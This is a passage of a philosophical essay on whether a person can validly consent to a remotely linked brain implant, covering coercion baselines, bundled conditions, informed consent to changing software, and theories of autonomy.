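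These statements are compatible. Patients who call the decision their own may mean that no doctor pressed them, and those who say they had no choice may mean that their illness had left them nothing else to try. The first meaning fits the absence-of-control account and the second fits Olsaretti's. The review therefore can't show which definition is correct, but it suggests that "I had no choice" is poor evidence of coercion and that "it was my decision" is poor evidence of decent alternatives.

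The people interviewed had all joined a trial, so the studies leave out anyone who felt free to refuse and did so, and all but one of the studies came from the United States or Europe. Some patients reported pressure from their families. In the low-quality study, very few recognised palliative care or no treatment as an option, which is the kind of belief that worries Henden and Bærøe. A French study of 17 patients found that people endured bad side effects to stay in a trial, and found stopping easier when a doctor told them to than when it felt like giving up. A doctor will eventually say that a trial drug has failed, but may never have reason to say this about a permanent link that works well.

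### Threats, offers and baselines

Anyone who defines voluntariness as the absence of control needs a way to tell when a proposal controls someone. The traditional answer is that threats control people and offers don't. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off if she does. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which Robert Nozick called the baseline in 1969. The baseline can be statistical (what would normally happen) or moral (what morally ought to happen).

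In Nozick's example, an owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave does something for him. Compared with an ordinary morning this is an offer, but compared with what the slave is owed it is a threat. Nozick judges the proposal against whichever of the two the recipient prefers. The slave would rather have what he is owed, which is not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

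Alan Wertheimer, whose work shaped much of the later debate in medical ethics, ties coercion to rights. In Steel and Wendler's version of his account, A coerces B by threatening to deprive B of something B is entitled to unless B does something for A. They imagine a charity that serves government-funded dinners to poor people. If its manager tells an eligible guest to bring a bottle of wine or go hungry, he coerces her, because she already has a right to the dinner. He doesn't coerce an acquaintance by setting the same condition for dinner at his home, even though the acquaintance faces the same choice.

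How the test case is classified depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what the woman would otherwise have, the provider is making an offer, because she will remain paralysed if she refuses and walk if she accepts.

If the comparison is with what she is owed, the answer depends on the provider. Suppose a national health service has undertaken to restore movement to everybody with her injury. She is then like the charity's guest, and the link is like the bottle of wine, because the service is threatening to withhold something she is entitled to. A private company that has no contract with her and has taken no public money looks more like the host at home, at least if nobody has a right to the newest treatment.

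A third comparison is with what the provider could easily give. Perhaps an engineer could disable remote control with a single setting and the implant would work just as well. The woman is then worse off than she would be with a slightly more generous provider. But being able to give something easily doesn't by itself create a duty to give it, just as the host has no duty to leave out the wine merely because it would be easy. A critic needs a further reason to call the proposal coercive.

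Kiener reports two accounts of when an offer is coercive. David Zimmerman argues that it is coercive if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a better situation. A company that bought the only rival implant without a link and took it off the market would fit his description. Joel Feinberg requires only that the offer leave the recipient no choice but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, even if the person making it did nothing to create her need. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment only if she sleeps with him.

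Feinberg explains why the millionaire's proposal is repellent, but his criterion comes close to making an ordinary surgeon's fee coercive as well. Kiener notes that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when it invalidates consent, which counts against relying on such definitions here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought several baselines useful and chose among them by what was at issue. Here the issue is whether the provider may rely on the woman's agreement, and it is hard to see how anyone could rely on agreement he obtained by wronging the person who gave it. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* attributes a similar principle to David Owens, who holds that an influence invalidates consent when it wrongs the consenter. So the moral baseline matters most, and the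 provider coerces the woman only if she is entitled to the treatment without the link.

The operation also changes her baseline. If a company tells her, once she can walk, that her legs will stop working unless she accepts new terms, it is threatening to take away something she has. The same wording could have been an offer before the operation.

### Inducement and exploitation

An offer that coerces nobody can still be too alluring. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* distinguishes three problems that ethicists call undue inducement: a large reward may distort how people see the risks, lead them to hide facts that would exclude them, or be impossible for them to resist. The woman might be so absorbed by the idea of walking that she doesn't take in the word "permanent", or she might conceal a history of seizures. A clinic can look for the first problem by asking her to explain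 the terms in her own words, and for the second by checking her records.

Irresistibility is harder to assess, because a sensible person would also accept a very good offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worry is that the offer makes proper reasoning impossible, but philosophers who have examined the idea tend to think this happens less often than ethics committees fear. Even free heroin seems resistible, since Henden and Bærøe report that only a third of participants in Swiss trials decided to take part when they had the choice.

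Misleading people is a more common danger. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, a review of twenty years of research, found little sign that doctors threatened patients. But it cites one author who reported that investigators often exaggerated a drug's efficacy or played down its toxic effects, and another who reported that clinicians emphasised reduced or waived fees when recruiting. A recruiter could emphasise a free implant in the same way. This does no harm if the recruiter is as frank about the link as about the price.

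Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject points out that it can leave both sides better off. Imagine a plumber who charges ten times his usual price on a freezing night. The householder understands the price, has not been threatened, and would rather pay than have her pipes burst. Her consent to let him in is valid, so he isn't trespassing, even though he is overcharging her. The woman in the test case gives the provider reach, rather than money, in return for her implant. If the provider takes a grossly excessive amount of reach, it may be exploiting her even though she gains enormously.

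Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, disagrees with this use of the word. He thinks exploitation normally requires defective consent as well as an unfair share. If he sells a car worth £10,000 for £3,000, he is exploited if he does so because the buyer lied to him, but not if he is rich and can't be bothered to haggle. He would say that a nurse who knowingly takes an underpaid job in a town with one hospital is not exploited, though he adds that she may still be treated unfairly. McLachlan (2021), in *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People*, reserves the term for breaches of duties that correspond to somebody's rights, and argues that desperation doesn't prevent valid consent. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. Wilkinson and McLachlan both allow that a person can validly consent to unfair terms.

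A provider might reply that it had no obligation to treat the woman at all, so treating her on hard terms can't be worse than not treating her. This is a serious reply, since she would prefer the hard terms to no treatment. But people who choose to deal with someone often acquire duties that strangers don't have. An employer, for example, must pay workers fairly even if he had no duty to hire them.

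Improving the terms seems the obvious remedy, but critics sometimes object that it also makes the offer more tempting. Wilkinson discusses this problem in India, where a rural woman can earn the equivalent of ten years' salary from a surrogate pregnancy. Raising the fee makes the bargain fairer but increases the worry about undue inducement. *Payment in challenge studies*, on research that deliberately infects volunteers, argues that exaggerated fears of this sort lead to unfairly low payment. The same reasoning applies to the woman offered the implant. Removing the link would make the offer more attractive, but it would be absurd to keep the link to protect her from temptation.

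### The cure and the link as one package

The central difficulty in the test case is that the provider bundles two things, so a patient who wants one has to take both. Bundling is common and often harmless. Steel and Wendler point out that people who join a trial must turn up at set times, wear a mask if asked and report side effects honestly. They then imagine researchers who also make participants wash their cars at weekends, and try to explain how washing cars differs from wearing a mask.

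One possible rule is that researchers may require of participants only what they need to answer the trial's scientific question. This rule supports a ruling by the US Office for Human Research Protections that trials offering a possible medical benefit may not require participants to let researchers keep their leftover blood and tissue for unrelated future studies. The office called such a requirement coercive.

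Steel and Wendler think the rule is too strict. Few people object when researchers make participants remove wedding rings before an MRI scan even if the metal wouldn't spoil the data, or keep participants who have taken a psychoactive drug in the clinic until it wears off. Few also object when researchers run a trial at five sites on weekday mornings because opening fifty sites day and night would waste money that other research needs.

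They propose that a condition of taking part in a study is appropriate if it helps to satisfy the ethical requirements of research and conflicts with none of them. They use a common list of seven requirements as an example: social value, scientific validity, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for participants. Requiring people to donate to a researcher's favourite charity is inappropriate because it excludes the poor and uses participants for the researcher's private ends. They argue that requiring people to let researchers keep leftover samples is usually appropriate because it helps future patients and adds almost no risk.

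Applied to the test case, their proposal divides each of the provider's three conditions:

| Condition | What could serve the treatment | What needs another justification |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent link | A connection for recalibration and repairs | Keeping her connected when the implant works without it |
| Automatic updates | Urgent security fixes | New functions that neither she nor her doctor has approved |
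| Emergency control | Steadying her legs when she stumbles | Using her arms in somebody else's emergency |

It is an engineering question whether an implant that moves the legs could work without an outside connection, as the RNS epilepsy stimulator does. The provider knows the most about this, but it also has an interest in saying that the connection is necessary.

The provider could borrow Steel and Wendler's argument about social value and say that recordings from permanently connected patients might improve everybody's implants, much as leftover tissue helps future research. This is a fair argument for sharing recordings, if the provider protects her privacy, but a poor one for remote control. Leftover tissue has already left the body, and Steel and Wendler say that researchers have collected samples from hundreds of millions of people without reports of moderate or serious harm. Remote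 control of a person's limbs has no such safety record, and a fault could make her fall down the stairs.

Steel and Wendler hold that nobody has a right to join a trial, but that people do have a right not to be turned away for inappropriate reasons. If the link is an inappropriate condition, then refusing to treat the woman without it deprives her of something she is entitled to, which makes the demand coercive by Wertheimer's definition. Steel and Wendler's account is about research, and a company selling a finished product might say that research ethics doesn't bind it. That defence is weaker for an implant than for most products, because a doctor has to put it in and doctors owe duties to their patients whoever pays.

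An inappropriate condition need not void the woman's consent to the rest of the offer. Suppose a participant agrees to wash the researchers' cars to get a trial drug. The researchers can't hold her to the washing, but it would be odd to say that they assaulted her when they injected the drug. By the same reasoning, the woman's consent can permit the surgeon to implant the device without permitting the system to use her arms for its own purposes. This works only if the treatment can be separated from the condition. If the remote system calculates every step she takes, disconnecting it would undo the cure, so she has to accept or refuse the whole offer.

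If the implant can be provided without the link, the provider can remove much of the doubt by offering it both ways. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* warns that people may not join a study voluntarily if it is their only way to get medical care, and recommends telling them clearly that their care doesn't depend on joining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses investigators who give poor patients a life-saving drug whether or not they enrol, which intuitively makes a decision to enrol more voluntary. If the woman chose the link when she could have had the implant without it, her choice would be much better evidence that she wanted the link than a signature on the combined form.

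The provider might still recruit many people. Surveys cited by Steel and Wendler suggest that 4 to 40 per cent of people would refuse to let researchers reuse their leftover samples. More would probably refuse a link that can move their limbs.

### When the offer is enhancement

A healthy woman can turn down superhuman strength and stay healthy, so the no-alternatives argument fails at its first step in her case. Her choice is easier to call voluntary than an ill person's on either account. Almost no one is owed the ability to lift 800 pounds, so the proposal counts as an offer under the moral baseline. The provider also has less leverage over her because she can reject bad terms without harming her health, although refusing may disadvantage her in other ways if rivals have already accepted.

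A healthy person's consent does not necessarily need less scrutiny. When an ill person's consent is doubtful, the benefit of treatment can sometimes help justify it. Henden and Bærøe suggest relaxing the usual standards, or letting a relative protect the patient's interests, if the risks are small and the benefits outweigh them. A healthy person has no illness that would help justify the risks of surgery and a permanent link, so the justification rests almost entirely on her permission. She can also be dazzled by the offer even if she isn't desperate. A clinic that showed healthy customers something like RIFT's video would have to check that they had thought about more than what it showed them.

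Illness again puts pressure on the patient to accept enhancement if the provider bundles it with a cure. A paralysed woman who can walk again only if she also accepts superhuman strength can't refuse the strength without giving up the chance to walk. If the treatment would work without the added strength, requiring her to accept it is more like demanding an unrelated favour, such as washing the researchers' cars, than like setting a safety rule, such as wearing a mask.

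## What a person can understand and agree to in advance

If nobody has pressured the woman in the test case, and the provider has offered her the implant with or without the link, her choice is free. But she may still not know what she is agreeing to. This is more likely with a linked system than with an ordinary operation, because the system's software changes after the surgery, its individual decisions are hard to explain, and living with it may change what she cares about.

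### How much she has to understand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual view that consent is sufficiently informed when a competent patient has received full disclosures, understands all of them and agrees on that basis. But Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, notes that patients and research participants regularly fail to understand basic facts that doctors disclose to them. If valid consent required this understanding, malpractice would be widespread. And if no feasible reform could get patients and participants to understand these facts, insisting that they do would stop valuable treatment and research.

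Millum and Bromwich ask for much less, holding that a person must understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They imagine Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early vaccine trial after his oncologist has carefully explained the form. A week later she asks whether he is worried about the risks, and he is surprised to hear of any, since she is a doctor. Miguel has misunderstood something important, but he knows that she is injecting him with a trial vaccine, and that seems to be enough to meet their three conditions.

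The oncologist must still disclose the risks. In a 2021 article, Millum and Bromwich argue that disclosure is required mainly to prevent a kind of illegitimate control, rather than because patients have to understand the facts. Someone who withholds relevant facts to get consent is steering the decision, so a provider that already plans to add mood adjustment next year would have to say so.

The hardest of Millum and Bromwich's three conditions is knowing what one is consenting to. They explain it as a shared understanding of how the boundaries between two people will change. A patient who thinks the doctor wants to "draw" his blood with a pencil has not permitted a needle. In a more difficult case, Vincent agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures a thin one and would have refused if he had seen the large one she uses. Millum and Bromwich don't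 think Vincent and the doctor have to picture the same thing. In a clinic, "needle" means a medical needle, which includes the large one but not the needle of a gramophone.

Even this lenient standard is demanding in the test case. The woman can misjudge the risk of infection as badly as Miguel misjudged his risks and still validly consent to the surgery. But remote control of her limbs is part of what she is permitting, not a side effect, so she has to understand it. If she thinks "emergency" means that she is about to fall, while the provider means any situation its software classes as urgent, they share an understanding only about falls, and her consent covers only those.

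### Mistaking a trial for treatment

The implant closest to hers is still experimental, so a real patient in her position would probably be joining a trial. If she doesn't understand how a trial differs from ordinary care, she has a therapeutic misconception. According to *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, researchers may assign treatments at random, restrict doses and other medicines, and run extra tests to see what the treatment does. A common mistake is to believe that they will tailor everything to the participant's needs.

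Someone who understands that she is in a trial may still misjudge the odds, which Horng and Grady call therapeutic misestimation. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* reports that they consider therapeutic misconception always ethically problematic, because the participant has mistaken one kind of activity for another, whereas the seriousness of a misestimation depends on its size and the person's circumstances. For a professional violinist, for example, badly underestimating the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips is very serious.

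For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on adaptive DBS. Consent and patients' understanding were a pressing concern for 74 per cent, and more than half had encountered related problems in their own studies. One said patients can forget that the treatment is experimental. Another said patients see DBS as "a silver bullet". The interviews recorded researchers' impressions and did not test what patients understood, so they don't show how common these misunderstandings are.

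Desperation seems to make patients' misunderstandings harder to correct. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* warns that in last-resort trials it may be impossible to prevent every misinterpretation, and urges researchers to tell patients that deep brain stimulation is not a miracle cure. *Opening the debate on deep brain stimulation for Alzheimer disease* argues that early trials of unproven treatments realistically benefit only research, so participants should understand that joining one is an act of altruism.

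With an adaptive implant, the misconception is partly true, because the device does adjust its stimulation to each patient's brain, even though the trial's protocol limits what her doctor may change for her benefit. The confusion could also outlast the trial. If the provider keeps learning from everyone connected to the system, some updates may mainly test ideas for future patients, and a patient who sees the link as part of her treatment has no obvious way to tell which updates these are.

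### When the software on the form is out of date

In February 2026, the first World Conference of Computational Neurosurgery produced the Declaration of Sydney, a set of ethical principles for AI in brain surgery. Di Ieva (2026) reports in *Sydney Declaration promises safeguards as AI reshapes frontiers of neurosurgery* that the declaration has 15 articles and over 100 signatories. He and two other members of the declaration's task force have since worked out what it means for patients with implants.

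In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano describe an illustrative patient who returns to the clinic 18 months after deep brain stimulation (DBS) surgery. His tremor has gone and he can walk, but the algorithm in his implant has changed twice since the operation, and the current version is not the one on his consent form. The clips and shunts that surgeons traditionally implanted stayed the same afterwards, whereas people the surgeon has never met can change what an adaptive device does. Tavallaii and colleagues recommend that consent forms distinguish the device from the algorithm, because the patient is agreeing to both.

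A patient's original consent can still cover a device after a software update. If he agreed to a device that adjusts stimulation within certain limits to relieve his tremor, his consent covers an update that does this more accurately, but not one that changes the device's purpose, raises the limits or sends his recordings somewhere new. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* similarly recommends that researchers working with children ask for consent again when they update, retrain or replace an AI model in ways that meaningfully alter the risks, the decisions or the use of data. It also recommends that they tell participants if the model turns out to work worse for their demographic group, and let them leave.

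It is hard to say who should judge whether a change is meaningful. The provider has an interest in calling it minor. A regulator may check that it is safe, but a safe update can still do something the patient never permitted.

An update can also turn healing into enhancement. Tavallaii and colleagues observe that only "a parameter and a conversation" separate a device that brings movement up to the normal level from one that pushes it further. An automatic update may change the parameter without anyone discussing it with the user.

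The treatment can get worse even if nobody updates the system. A decoder's accuracy may decline so slowly that neither patient nor doctor notices for months. The patient can accept this risk in advance, provided someone has explained it and told him who will monitor the device.

Tavallaii and colleagues are more pessimistic about recordings. They conclude that a patient's original consent cannot extend to things that a model built in 2030 may infer from his brain signal but that nobody could infer when he signed. This is too strong, because even though he can't list those inferences in advance, he can forbid any analysis of his recordings, by present or future models, except to treat his tremor. Their worry is justified when the consent form lets the manufacturer keep the recordings without limiting their use.

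### Explaining what the system does

A patient may know which version she has without knowing why it acted at a particular moment. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski compares closed-loop devices for soldiers to autocorrect, which can change a writer's meaning before she notices. He doubts that someone who agrees to use such a device can understand its influence on her from moment to moment. One researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about adaptive DBS, saying "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point".

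*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) argues against making full technical transparency the goal. Most doctors don't want every detail of an algorithm, and too much information can overwhelm them when they are short of time. They want explanations they can use, such as how a brain signal relates to a patient's symptoms. Existing methods rarely provide these, and the paper cites a review in which only about 9 per cent of studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology used any explanation method.

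They propose instead that an explanation should help a doctor or patient decide what to do, and that it doesn't need to show a neural network's weights. If an AI recommends the first deep brain stimulation (DBS) settings for someone with Parkinson's disease, the explanation should include which of the patient's data the AI used, how similar settings have worked before, what the published evidence supports, and the benefits and safety concerns.

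This is a sensible standard for a doctor choosing settings, but consent serves a different purpose because it comes before the decisions being explained. Before she agrees, the woman needs to know which parts of her body and brain the system may act on, for what purposes and how strongly, who can change these limits, and how she can stop the system. She can be told all this without an explanation of any individual decision. Full transparency would not necessarily help, either. The device that stimulated at signs of craving followed a short rule, but neither participant could have worked out from it how often the device would stimulate. They would have learned more from the researchers' daily cap.

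Schopp and colleagues recognise that patients need more explanation than doctors do, and they want minimum standards for informed consent. They think patients should know whether a human, a machine or both made a decision, and should always be able to switch the device off. They add that, depending on their condition, patients should not have to decide on the stimulation paradigm. It makes sense to spare a patient from choosing the width of an electrical pulse, but she should decide whether a device that treats her legs should also treat her mood.

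Explanations of single decisions matter more once the system is running, because permission often depends on purpose. The woman has allowed the system to move her leg to prevent a fall, so if it moves her leg, she needs to know why to tell whether she had agreed to that movement. A useful simplification may not be enough here. Schopp and colleagues suggest, among other methods, using a second model to approximate the one in control, and the approximation could give "risk of falling" as the reason when the actual cause was something else. They do require explanations to be faithful to the underlying model, which is a stricter test than whether a doctor finds them helpful.

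One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues suggested that the device could warn the patient before changing its stimulation and let her override the change. At the usual detection rate of the epilepsy implant, this would mean 25 to 83 warnings an hour, day and night. Warnings are more practical for rare and important acts, such as taking control of a limb, unless an emergency leaves no time for them.

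### Not knowing what it will be like

Even perfect information about the device would leave out how it feels to live with it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that this creates a problem for rational choice. On the standard theory, a person choosing between options estimates how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for her. The value of accepting the implant is then

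EV(implant) = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and vᵢ is its value to her. A doctor can help with the probabilities. But if nobody can know what an outcome is like before living through it, she has no reliable way to fill in its value by imagining it. Some experiences also change what a person values. She might now find it horrible to have legs that sometimes move by themselves, and in two years not mind at all. The calculation doesn't tell her which of these values to use.

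Paul's best-known examples are becoming a vampire and becoming a parent. She suggests that people can choose such experiences rationally if they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. This is less helpful to a paralysed woman who wants to walk and may not be curious about becoming someone else.

Talking to people who already have implants would help somewhat. But *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) reports that potential BCI users in one interview study thought mainly about independence, communication and privacy, and none expected a device to start feeling like part of them. In another study, even technical experts struggled to anticipate what long-term use would be like.

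Consent to an implant may still be valid, because Paul's argument is about choosing rationally, and people can permit things without being able to work out their value. Parents-to-be consent to fertility treatment before they know what parenthood is like, and women consent to mastectomies before they know what it is like to live without a breast. Millum and Bromwich give the example of Ezra, who agrees to have sex for the first time and is disappointed. He couldn't have known how it would feel, but his consent was valid because he knew how and where his partner would touch him.

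Zhao and Lin largely accept this reply. They say childbirth, illness and mastectomy can be transformative too, so transformation alone doesn't set brain implants apart. In their view, a patient can validly consent to implantation without knowing what life with the device will be like. They doubt only that her original consent can settle later decisions about removing a device that has become part of how she acts.

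The reply works because a woman who agrees to a mastectomy knows what the surgeon will do, even though she doesn't know what it will be like. With an open-ended link, the woman in the test case may know neither. Parenthood also differs from the link because no company can decide how a baby changes what its parents care about, whereas a system that adjusts the woman's mood can influence how she feels about the next update.

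### Four forms of consent and three updates

The form of an agreement determines how much of this uncertainty it can handle. Specific consent permits a described act for a described purpose. Broad consent permits a range of future acts within stated limits, and blanket consent sets no limits. With dynamic consent, the provider asks the patient to decide again as circumstances change. Zhao and Lin propose this for implants, with periodic meetings where patients renew or revise their consent.

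Suppose the woman has agreed to an implant that restores her movement. Over the next few years, the provider develops three updates. The first predicts tremors from her brain recordings and adjusts the stimulation to prevent them. The second adjusts her mood. The third lets the system use her limbs to help a bystander. The table is based on the assumption that her broad consent covers only updates that help her move her own body as she wants.

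| Update | Specific | Broad | Blanket | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor prediction | Only if the agreement included steadying her movements | Yes, for steadying her movements | In words, yes | Yes, if she agrees when asked |
| Mood adjustment | No | No | In words, yes | Yes, if she agrees before it starts |
| Helping a bystander | No | No | In words, yes | Only if she agrees before the emergency |

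Broad consent suits tremor prediction best. Preventing a tremor serves the purpose the patient agreed to and acts on the same part of her life, so asking her again would add little. But the prediction may also reveal that she is developing a disease. Her agreement about movement doesn't cover whether she wants to know that, or whether anyone else may know it, so she should decide separately about any new diagnosis.

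Mood adjustment needs a new and specific decision, even if it uses the same electrodes, because the purpose is different and so is the harm if the system makes a mistake. A researcher in the study by Muñoz and colleagues imagined a device that detects hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, but mistakes a patient's happiness at a family wedding for it. The device lowers her mood and she becomes depressed again. A broader agreement to treat "neurological and psychiatric conditions" might cover treatment for depression, but it wouldn't cover making a healthy person calmer or more cheerful. The provider should ask the patient before the system begins to alter her mood, and give her time to discuss the decision with someone else.

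The bystander update changes whom the system serves. If the woman reaches for a stranger in a burning building and the implant moves her arms as she intends, it does what she agreed to, but if she hesitates and the system moves her anyway, it puts her body at risk for another person's benefit. She might well agree to that, but there may be no time to ask during the fire, so even a provider that uses dynamic consent needs her answer beforehand. Any standing permission she gives should set limits, for example on how much danger the system may put her in.

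The wording of blanket consent covers all three updates, and its main attraction is that nobody has to ask again. Temple Health, an American hospital network, uses the word "blanket" for consent forms that contain only boilerplate, such as a statement that the patient has understood all potential risks, side effects and alternatives. It describes these forms as a defensive response to uncertainty about how much to disclose. Even when signed, such a form is poor evidence of what the patient understood.

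Dynamic consent gives her more say, but people who have to approve every minor change may find the questions a burden and stop reading them. The reasonable arrangement is probably to get broad consent for updates that keep to the original purpose and limits, and to ask her again about everything else.

### Agreeing to whatever the system decides

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a similar difficulty with generative AI, which produces new text, images or speech after training on existing data. They call it the scope problem. People often don't know that a company is using their data, and those who do can agree to the initial use but can't foresee everything a system may later generate from it. Their example is a voice actor who provides recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also generate hate speech, a political endorsement or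 financial advice in her voice. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that informed consent becomes impossible.

Their example supports a narrower claim. The actor clearly consented to audiobooks, and the political endorsement falls outside that consent. A company that produces the endorsement has acted without her permission, much like a surgeon who adds an experimental procedure to an agreed operation. Foresight becomes a problem only if her contract allows any use of her voice, because then nobody could have told her what she was permitting. Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that removing a person's data from a trained model is very hard, so a mistake about the scope of consent may be difficult to undo.

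The equivalent in the test case is an agreement to "whatever the system later decides". People use phrases like this successfully because both parties know roughly what the unstated limits are. A diner who asks for whatever the chef recommends hasn't agreed to buy a case of champagne. A patient may tell her surgeon to do whatever seems best once he has seen the problem, and both of them know that she means whatever is best for her condition.

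A linked system has much less of this shared background. No profession has settled what such a system may do with a connected person's body, and the versions that will make later decisions don't exist when she signs. By Millum and Bromwich's standard, the phrase permits only what she and the provider both take it to include, which is probably restoring her movement, keeping the implant safe and catching her when she falls. It doesn't include changing her mood or rescuing strangers from burning buildings if they never discussed those things.

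The provider could reply that she meant the phrase literally and wants to permit anything at all. In that case, she is appointing a decision-maker, as people do when they give a relative power of attorney. An appointment has definite content only if she knows whom she is appointing and for which decisions. A relative will still be the same person next year, but the system's aims may change after an update or after another company buys the provider.

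One way to check an agreement before signing is to describe a dozen possible acts to the person and the provider separately, and ask each which ones it permits. Where their answers match, the person is consenting to something definite. If both can say only that the system will decide, they have agreed on who will choose, but the person hasn't yet permitted any particular act.

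## What losing autonomy to the system would mean

Even if the woman and the provider agree on every act the system may perform, she might not govern herself under that agreement. People can validly consent to arrangements that reduce their self-government, as a recruit does when he joins an army.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether people can act without constraints, while autonomy concerns whether the desires and values that move them are independent and authentic. A prisoner may have values that are entirely his own but be unable to act on them, while a rich man whose adviser has shaped all his tastes can go anywhere he likes but may not govern himself. A linked system could threaten a person's freedom or their autonomy.

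### Four accounts of self-government

Everyone's decisions have outside causes, so a theory of autonomy has to explain which influences undermine self-government and which merely play a part in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers largely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but disagree about how they prevent people from governing themselves.

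Harry Frankfurt's 1971 answer relies on desires about desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt calls the second desire a "second-order volition", meaning a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, he thinks people have free will when they are free to will what they want to will. The unwilling addict acts on a desire he would rather not act on, so his will isn't free. A willing addict, who has no objection to his addiction, counts as autonomous on a strict version of this view even though he couldn't have resisted.

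On such a view, it doesn't matter where a person's higher-order desires came from, so a system that changed both what the woman wanted and what she thought of wanting it would leave her fully autonomous. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) also mentions a familiar regress objection. If a desire counts as one's own only when a second-order desire backs it, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order desire to back it, and so on.

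Gerald Dworkin tried to address the problem of origins by requiring that nothing influence the process of identifying with one's desires so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Vice argues that people can meet Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. The requirement also leaves much of the original question unanswered, because we still need to know which influences make the process alien. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, observes that theories of this type put no limits on what an autonomous person may value, as long as she accepts her values on her own.

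In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a theory of moral responsibility that many philosophers also apply to autonomy. In this theory, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the mechanism, or process, that produces it responds to reasons and is her own. To test whether the mechanism responds to reasons, we keep it the same and change the reasons. If the woman is driving to a friend's house but would have stayed at home on learning that the bridge had collapsed, her deliberation passes the test, whereas a compulsion that would have sent her out anyway fails.

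A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which means she sees herself as the source of what it produces and accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for the results. She can't do this with a device that scientists implanted secretly, because she doesn't know it is there, but she might with one she has knowingly lived with for ten years. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes a deep rift between theories based only on the structure or history of a person's attitudes and theories that also require a capacity to recognise and respond to reasons.

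Alfred Mele thinks that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to hold her values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines two equally talented philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because over the years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth has other interests until the dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. The next morning, both women endorse their values and reason well from them. Mele thinks Beth does not hold hers autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't shed.

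Derk Pereboom draws a more radical conclusion from manipulation. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he tells four stories in which a man called Plum commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists produce Plum's thoughts by remote signal but make sure that he endorses his motives and responds to reasons. In the second, they programme him at the start of his life and then leave him alone. In the third, a strict upbringing makes him equally selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first story and that no difference between one story and the next could make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth either.

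Defenders of responsibility can look for a relevant difference between programming and upbringing, and Mele's emphasis on bypassing a person's capacities suggests one. Michael McKenna instead reverses the argument, saying that if an ordinary man can be responsible in a determined world, perhaps the manipulated Plum can be too.

If Pereboom is right and the world is determined, the link can't take this sort of responsibility away from the woman, because nobody has it. But remote control would still be objectionable, because it matters to the woman whether a company can adjust her motives to suit itself, even if nobody is ultimately in charge of their own.

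Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in a collection published in 2000, emphasise a person's dealings with others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other people can prevent someone from governing herself by keeping her from developing the self-respect and self-trust she needs to form her own point of view. Dependence alone needn't do this, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers of autonomy try to reconcile social ties with self-determination. The woman may stop trusting her own judgment if a system corrects her a hundred times a day without explanation, but she may trust it more if the system reliably helps her do what she has decided to do.

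### The controller who never intervenes

The system in the test case has a power it may never use. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about an imaginary controller in the same position.

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) tries to refute the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. It first considers a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons before somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics and acts out of fear alone, he isn't responsible. But suppose the threat would have been enough to make him act, yet he acts only because of his earlier decision. The threat then seems irrelevant to his responsibility, because it didn't influence what he did.

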